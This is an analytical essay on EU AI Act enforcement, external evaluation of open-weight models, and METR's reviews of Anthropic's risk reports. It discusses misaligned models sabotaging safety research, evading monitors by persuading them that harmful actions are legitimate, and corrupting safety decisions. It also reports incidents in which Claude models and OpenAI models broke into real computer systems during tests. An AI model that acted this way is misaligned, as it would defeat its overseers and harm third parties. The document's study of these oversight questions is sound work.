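These duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with €200 billion in turnover is €6 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

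The unit that uses these powers is small, with 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing.

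### When outsiders must test a model

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to give developers a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Before launching a model, a company that has signed this chapter goes through five steps:

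1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.
2. It tests the model itself, trying at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would.
3. It has independent outside evaluators test the model for each risk, unless an exception applies.
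4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It reports to the AI Office, including at least five random samples from each relevant test and any available reports from the evaluators.

The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, keep their systems secure and, if they will see trade secrets, sign a confidentiality agreement. They must not depend on the developer or its associates for money, operations or management. Meta presumably could not use Scale AI, because it owns 49% of the company.

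A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing model, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, although it has to justify itself to the AI Office.

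The developer still decides whether to release the model, without needing the AI Office's approval, and its report is due only by the day of the launch. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report giving its reasons for going ahead, then the full report up to 15 business days after the launch. This delay is tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw, but with open weights the office might first see the test results three weeks after people had begun copying the model.

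### Opening a model that is already in use

The code's examples of safety measures include keeping a model's weights private at first. A developer that later publishes them therefore removes a safeguard. The developer must update its report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. Publishing the weights should usually meet that test, because it lets users do things they could not do before, such as training the model to stop refusing requests.

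The timing of the new assessment is less clear. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it only has to update the report within a "reasonable" time. A developer that publishes the same weights it has been hosting could argue that it has changed people's access, not the model. The AI Office could settle this by announcing that publishing weights always counts as a deliberate change.

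The code is more helpful during the waiting period. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This would give evaluators more independence than METR had, since it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Researchers could spend the months before a planned opening attacking this less protected version and publish what they find.

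### Parity with a safe reference model

The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer compare its model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the code in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes this for the developer's own models. It also presumes it when the developer has the weights and everything else it would need to assess the reference fully.
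- There is no other good reason to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pose no materially different danger, score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick tests, and have no known feature likely to increase the risk materially. The developer may ignore a negligible margin of error and minor capability gains that add no material risk.

This improves on an ordinary parity condition because the reference model's own risks must be acceptable. Under the code, a developer could use GLM-5.3 as a reference only if Z.AI had completed the assessment and nobody had good grounds to doubt the result. But Z.AI itself would have judged the risks acceptable, so the comparison can still rest on self-certification.

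The code also contains a cruder parity rule, for security. A developer need not follow the code's measures against theft if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download, even if the downloadable model is unsafe. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little, but the availability of a more capable model would be a poor reason to publish a dangerous one.

### An imagined release

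Suppose a developer wants to open a model called Fir and says it is no riskier than Elm, which another company opened in spring 2026. Because Elm came out after July 2025, it can serve as the reference only if its developer assessed it and reported to the AI Office, however many people have downloaded it. Fir's developer may have to ask whether this was done, because the full report need not be public.

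Next, Fir's developer has to know enough about Elm. The developer can download Elm, retrain it and measure its capabilities, but probably can't see the training data or the records of safety training. It would have to persuade the AI Office that it knows enough without them.

The developer then compares scores, and the result depends heavily on what counts as "negligible". Suppose it runs ten tests with independent errors, and Fir and Elm are equally capable. If Fir had to score no higher than Elm on every test, its chance of passing would be about 0.1%. If the developer allowed a margin of twice the typical error in the difference between two scores, the chance would rise to 79%. But a model that was truly better than Elm by one such error on every test would then have an 18% chance of passing.

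The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about Elm. This has the opposite effect, and a strict reading would admit only models that are clearly weaker than the reference. The choice of tests also matters, because quick public tests can make two models look equal when private tests do not, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.

Finally, the developer looks for other differences between Fir and Elm. For example, if Fir runs on a laptop and Elm needs a data centre, many more people could misuse Fir. If Fir passes for hacking but not for biology, outside evaluators only have to test it for biology.

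If Fir passes for every risk, its developer sends the AI Office a justification and can publish the weights without any outside evaluation. The developer doesn't have to publish even a summary of its report. If Elm later turns out to be dangerous and loses its status as a reference, Fir's developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the assessments it skipped, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

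The developer might prefer to compare Fir with its own closed model, which it knows far better. The code does not require the reference model to be open. But if the closed model's risks were acceptable only because of filters and monitoring, the comparison should fail, since an open copy would have neither.

### How much an evaluator can see

Under the code, outside evaluators must get "adequate" access, including to a model's inner workings where "appropriate". To make this more definite, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each including everything in the one before, and matches them to three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate".

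| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model with filters off, question a version trained without refusals, and read the model's reasoning | Topics in the training data, hidden instructions, safeguards and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on any data and see the probability it gives each word | How it ran its own tests and which settings it uses | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
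| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations and choose what fine-tuning rewards | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the code and companies can already meet AL2. They caution that meeting either standard doesn't guarantee compliance. Evaluators often get less time than AL1 allows. Anthropic gave outside testers about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one company reported that the longest continuous access it had given before a release was between three and five weeks.

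Besides delaying release, a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model. If it does so during the 20 days, the evaluators may end up testing a different version from the one it releases. For open weights, the developer should freeze the model and publish its hash before the evaluation starts.

The usual objection to AL3 is that evaluators could leak trade secrets or help someone reconstruct the weights. This objection is much weaker for a developer that plans to publish the weights anyway. The developer still has to protect them until it makes a final decision, because it might decide not to publish after seeing the test results. It could protect them by having evaluators work on its premises. It may also have good reasons to keep its training data secret.

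Charnock and colleagues do not discuss release conditions, but their levels help to show what each one would need.

Delay and successor conditions need none of the three levels, because the public can check a date or a product launch and identify the file by its hash.

**A parity condition** needs at least AL2. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, and an evaluator who can only ask it questions would miss what it can do after fine-tuning, which matters most. AL3 is better where a mistake could be catastrophic, since it gives the evaluator more ways to uncover hidden abilities.

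To check a clean-record condition, the verifier needs usage logs and an estimate of how much misuse the monitoring caught. Even AL3 doesn't include these, because the levels cover the model and the developer's tests rather than what users did. The verifier also needs AL2 to learn what users could do without the safeguards.

Incident reports could help a verifier check a developer's claim to a clean record. Signatories to the code must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, and they must keep the records for at least five years. But this check depends on how well developers report incidents. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into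 Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

### Choices between open and closed

A developer that fails a release condition doesn't have to keep its model entirely private. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes several tiers of access. It describes four outcomes but doesn't number the tiers or set a required score for each.

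| Access | When it would suit | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Testing shows that release is sufficiently safe, as it may for most models | No |
| Vetted researchers can download the weights | The model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value | Only if no copy leaks |
| Researchers use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach | Research is useful but sharing the weights is too risky | Yes |
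| No release | No tier is safe enough | Not applicable |

The evidence would come from testing models against specific threats, such as an attempt to make a pathogen. A developer could present it in a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims to evidence. National AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set the thresholds and test methods, and governments would enforce the rules. Özcan and colleagues also suggest pairing the institutes with security agencies, so that classified knowledge could inform the tests. They do not say who would make the final decision about a particular model.

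Weights shared only with the vetted tier can still leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. A developer should therefore share weights this way only if it could tolerate a leak, and showing that it could requires nearly as much evidence as full publication. The sandbox is the better place to gather that evidence, because evaluators could fine-tune the model there and report what they found while the developer could still decide against release.

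### Limits of the duty

The code commits its signatories to outside evaluation, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not explicitly require. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains that commitment. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can try to demonstrate compliance by other means, perhaps without an outside evaluator. How much it gains by refusing to sign depends on whether the AI Office accepts internal testing as an adequate substitute.

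Evaluators are also scarce, though probably not too scarce for the code to work. Suppose ten developers each launch four models a year, and a team of five spends 20 working days testing each model for each of the four main risks. That would take 16,000 days of work a year, or about 73 people working full time. Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes employ a few hundred. The shortage would be worse in specialised fields such as biological weapons, and when several companies launch models in the same month.

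The rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The Act covers a Chinese company that offers a model in the EU, but a company with no European customers or assets has little reason to fear a fine. The AI Office could press websites to remove the files, but Europeans could still get copies elsewhere. EU rules might then delay a European developer's model while a similar foreign one circulates freely.

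The AI Office has its best opportunity to evaluate a model when the developer sells access to it in the EU first and announces that it will publish the weights later. The office then knows which model to ask for and has time to test it. It could demand a version without refusals, hire specialists and give its verdict before the weights are published.

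## METR and Anthropic in 2026: what an outside review can establish

In October 2026 METR, the non-profit that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published a review of a safety claim by Anthropic. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so the review did not concern an open-weight release. But METR stated what it had read, what the public could not read and how much control Anthropic had over the text, so outsiders can judge how much the review could establish.

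### Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers the models that the company had on 15 July. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses its models for its own research, so a misaligned one might sabotage safety experiments or weaken the systems that monitor it. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Its main claims were these:

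1. The models probably can't do much serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about would do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment that affects everything a model does.
4. Anthropic may have missed severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but the expected harm is low.
5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes that misalignment might otherwise cause.

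Anthropic also included a review of the argument by Claude. That may help to catch mistakes, but it is hardly an independent check.

### METR's verdict

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

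The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included passages the company had withheld from the public. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could delete any part of the review or veto it entirely. It deleted nothing, and its comments led METR to change some wording and improve the method of an experiment, but not to change any conclusion.

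*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes METR's more specific objections. Anthropic had used tests of covert ability to judge whether a model could evade its internal monitoring. METR thought these tests missed an important tactic, in which the model acts openly and persuades the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since done this in real incidents. Some incidents also fitted the fourth claim's category of severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations. These few cases weaken Anthropic's reasons for expecting little harm from such misalignment, though they don't prove that it is common.

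METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack its whole monitoring system to find weaknesses. It also wanted the company to consider a threat missing from its list, that AI could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

### What the withheld passages changed

The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also raised its estimate of the risk from two ways a model might sabotage safety research, and advised Anthropic to publish four pieces of the withheld information.

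Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, because an account of how monitoring failed could help someone defeat it. But leaving them out gave readers of the public report too favourable a picture. METR corrected that picture without printing the examples, which was probably the most useful thing it did.

A second case from the same report concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been true, but "about two" would have been more informative. Anyone who certifies that a model is below a threshold should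 therefore also say how far below it is and how uncertain the measurement was.

METR had much more access for that later work, but Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the deletions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says had several plausible readings.

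Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, had warned against relying on this kind of trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" most safety claims, because companies state them too loosely for anyone to prove or disprove. A developer setting a release condition can avoid part of this problem by naming the tests and passing scores in advance.

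### Why the verdict expires

A calculation shows why the reason for METR's verdict matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that it would try if able, and a 25% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is the product of the three, 0.1%. If a later model is much more capable and the first figure rises to 60%, the risk rises to 3%, even though the model is no more inclined to do harm and the safeguards are no worse. To return to 0.1%, the company would have to greatly reduce the other two figures, and METR found the evidence on both weak.

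Models can improve faster than reviewers can publish. METR published its review 97 days after the date Anthropic's claim covered. By then, METR had examined a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

If Anthropic published the weights, its monitoring would not cover downloaded copies, so the chance that safeguards fail would rise to nearly 100%. Somebody could also retrain the model to pursue harmful aims, so its original inclinations would offer little protection. The risk would then be close to the 2% chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe. Limited capability is therefore the best available reason to call an open-weight model safe, provided that the limits also hold for versions that other people retrain later.

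An earlier METR review shows another advantage that a verifier of open weights would lack. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) found serious faults in the evidence, including a staff survey that was too small and in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of such automation, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate any key field.

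Some of that evidence existed only because people had been using the model for months. With a hosted model, a reviewer can use later evidence to support a weak argument. Someone verifying that the conditions for opening weights have been met has to decide before anyone has used the model without restrictions.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) defines four assurance levels, which differ in how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

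| Level | What the auditors do | What their conclusion can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the model from outside and read a limited set of documents | Claims about a particular model, if the company's information is accurate | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | See more internal information, repeat some tests and examine risks across the company | Claims about the company as well as its models, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
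| 3 | Take few assumptions for granted and examine all relevant systems and procedures | Claims that the company might have tried to falsify | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Obtain enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | Claims that outsiders can rely on without trusting the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review belongs at about level 1. It went beyond an ordinary level 1 audit because the reviewers read about incidents that the public couldn't see and assessed Anthropic's monitoring as well as its models. But nearly everything they knew came from one document that Anthropic wrote. If the company had left an embarrassing incident out of the internal version too, METR would have had no way to find it.

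Other reviews went further. SecureBio, which had also tested gpt-oss, reviewed Anthropic's February claims about chemical and biological weapons. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. That is a strong level 1 audit, but it still relied on the company's answers. METR came closer to level 2 in November, when it used extensive internal data to assess Anthropic's research speed and to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With this access, METR agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

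A clean-record condition would need at least level 2, because the developer has an obvious reason to omit incidents from what it writes for the verifier.

Brundage and colleagues draw on financial auditing, where outsiders routinely vouch for records that the public can't see. Financial auditors have two advantages over AI auditors. They check accounts against agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, and they can get evidence from someone other than the client, for instance by asking the client's bank to confirm its balance. In AI, nobody has settled what counts as adequate safety, and developers hold most of the evidence about their own models.

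Financial auditors also have a regulator. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can penalise them for poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

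Such a regulator could check METR's work without making Anthropic's secrets public. For example, it could read the unedited evidence behind one in ten reviews and publish whether that evidence supported METR's verdict. At present, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can make this check.

### Two sets of secrets

A developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its weights or training data, and an evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its test questions. The developer might read the questions if the tests run on its computers, but someone might steal the weights if the developer sends them to the evaluator.

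Theft is a realistic worry. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A group of METR's size might not be able to protect a leading model's weights against a foreign intelligence service.

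Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects the developer's secrets fairly well but doesn't protect the evaluator's at all. They also suggest having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary or analysis. For instance, an auditor could ask whether any training document described how to culture a particular virus, without seeing the documents. The auditor would have to be able to trust the AI system, so the developer shouldn't be the only one to choose or configure it.

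The sealed hardware that Audrey Tang proposed for public tests could protect both sides:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The chip proves to each of them that it is running that program and no other.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the sealed area and releases only the results that both sides agreed to in advance.
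5. It then deletes the weights and the questions.

A score alone leaves out much of what a good evaluator looks for. An evaluator who reads the model's full answers may notice that the model recognised the test or failed because of faulty software. But releasing those answers from the sealed area may reveal the questions to the developer or the model's unreleased abilities to the evaluator. One compromise is to let only the evaluator read a random sample of the answers, in a room where nobody can copy them.

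### Whether METR is independent

METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is far too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It also gets free use of the companies' models, which Gyges considers worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces a further $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research institute. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

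Gyges suspects that the donors always meant that money for METR but concedes there is no proof. METR's published criticism of Anthropic also counts against the idea that it is merely a friendly reviewer. But its reviews from May, October and November all found fault with Anthropic's evidence or methods and then accepted that the risk was low. A fair evaluator would produce that record if the risk really was low, but so would one willing to criticise everything except the conclusion. Strict rules on conflicts of interest exist because outsiders usually can't tell the two apart.

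A more practical objection is that METR is small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Even with full access, a team that size has to choose a few questions and leave the rest to Anthropic.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator depends on the developer's employees to explain what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

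OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

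Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, and METR would have no way of knowing what they left out.

A contract could reduce this problem by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator without asking permission, and by sending disputes to someone outside the employee's chain of command. Anthropic took a step in this direction six days after OpenAI's announcement, when it encouraged its employees to speak to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague working on misalignment risks.

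### When the testers make the mistake

Independent testers can also be careless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

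Evaluators that all use one vendor's test environment are exposed to the same mistakes. Before testing a model without safeguards, an evaluator should confirm for itself that the environment is isolated, and then monitor the network during the test.

The cause was also open to dispute. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and had later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both weak operational security and the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A developer would usually prefer to blame a contractor's settings, so an outsider should examine the transcripts before anyone classes such an incident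 as consistent with a clean record. Anthropic planned to have METR do this.

METR's involvement had already helped. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it found the fourth only while assembling material for METR, when it discovered that the search had missed some relevant transcripts.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Six people each reading 100 transcripts per working day would need about 60 years to read the flagged ones. If each of the four incidents occupied one flagged transcript, a random sample of 10,000 flagged transcripts would have only about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. An auditor therefore has to rely on AI to search records on this scale, preferably a model from a different company. The auditor should first check that the model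 can find planted examples of misconduct.

### Making a refusal count

An auditor's refusal to sign off matters only if people hear about it before the developer acts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review. If METR had concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic had used its veto, the public might have heard nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out better terms for METR's later work. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, except to customer data, legal advice and, normally, the design of its models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and can tell the public what access it had. Anthropic may still remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still see only what the company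 selects and need its permission to publish.

For a release condition, the contract should go further and give the developer no control over the verdict. By a fixed date before the weights are due, the verifier would announce that the condition was met, that it was not met, or that the evidence was insufficient. If the verifier announced nothing, the public should assume that it had not confirmed the condition was met. The developer could still remove trade secrets from the verifier's explanation.

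**Access** also has to be guaranteed. METR's access to Anthropic has varied between reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) drew on edited and unedited drafts and interviews with staff. In March 2026 METR (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the October review it had only the internal report. Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges points out that a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Anthropic brought in METR voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. A contract could guarantee the reviewer a set number of weeks with the exact files due for publication, and bar the developer from ending the review after seeing early results.

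Someone other than the developer should also be able to start a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

How to pay outside evaluators while keeping them independent remains unsolved. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially and that, in the long run, a shared fund or government should pay them. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a large consultancy, for its evaluation work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but this arrangement also has drawbacks. METR had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.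 The auditors that companies must hire under the White House Accord will face the same choice between taking the client's money and working on a small budget. With a shared fund, an independent body could choose and pay the auditor.

Liability for wrong approvals would give auditors a reason to refuse to approve a developer's claim. Suppose an auditor thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being false, and that refusing to approve it would lose the auditor $1 million in future work. On money alone, the auditor would refuse only if a wrong approval would cost it more than $10 million. If only one in five wrong approvals were discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. A group of 35 people couldn't pay that without insurance, and insurers would want to inspect its methods before covering it.

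Auditors should be liable for negligence or dishonesty but not for every honest mistake, because otherwise nobody competent would take the work. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. If the developer publishes the weights against the auditor's advice, it should carry more of the liability. A court could then treat its decision to disregard the advice as evidence that it knew of the danger. This would give the auditor considerable influence over the decision without a veto.
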